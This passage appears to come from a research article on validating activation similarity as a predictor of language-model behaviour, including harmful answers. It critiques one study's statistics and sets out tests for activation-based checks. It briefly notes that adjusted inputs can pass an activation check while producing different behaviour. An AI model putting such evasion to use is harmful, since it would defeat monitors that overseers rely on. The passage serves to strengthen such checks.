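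Kwon and colleagues used different questions to measure similarity and behaviour, so shared questions cannot explain the correlations. With only 18 instructions, however, a single correlation of 0.89 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.96, and one of 0.67 has an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.87. The advantage over text similarity is therefore clearer for capital letters than for harmful answers. They also chose the layer with the highest correlation. They describe the instructions used for this choice as held out, but list only one set for each behaviour, so the choice may have inflated the results.

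Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlational. In a substitution test, researchers could insert the activation produced by the training instruction into a run with a neutral instruction, then check whether the behaviour returns more often than with norm-matched controls.

Their result is compatible with the failures described earlier because it is a weaker claim. It concerns a ranking of instructions by their average similarity to a reference that training had linked to the behaviour, and it can hold even when two inputs with close activations get different answers.

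### Evidence for a particular use

Researchers should test activation similarity separately for each use. They should first specify the model version, layer, token positions and similarity measure, and decide which outputs count as the same. They can then choose a similarity threshold on one set of inputs and test it on another. If the aim is to predict the effect of new instructions, the second set needs to contain new instructions, not just new questions.

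If the outputs match for all 300 randomly sampled test pairs above the threshold, the true mismatch rate among such pairs is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. But this is useful only if mismatches are more common below the threshold. If 99.5% of all pairs get the same output, 300 matches in a row are unsurprising even if activation similarity doesn't predict behaviour. A simpler measure, such as word overlap, should get the same test, since it may predict behaviour just as well.

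The test inputs need to include difficult cases that matter where the check will be used. For medical instructions, these include pairs like "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug". If people or programs can adjust their inputs to pass the check, the test should also include such adjusted inputs, because a search can find inputs that produce highly similar activations but different behaviour.

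The strength of evidence needed depends on the decision. A good correlation on new prompts is enough to choose which prompts to test first, as long as the others also get some testing. Approving rewrites without human review requires a low error rate on difficult cases. Claiming that an activation causes a behaviour requires a substitution test. Any change to the model requires a new behavioural test, even if the activations stay the same, because further training only the readout can change the outputs.
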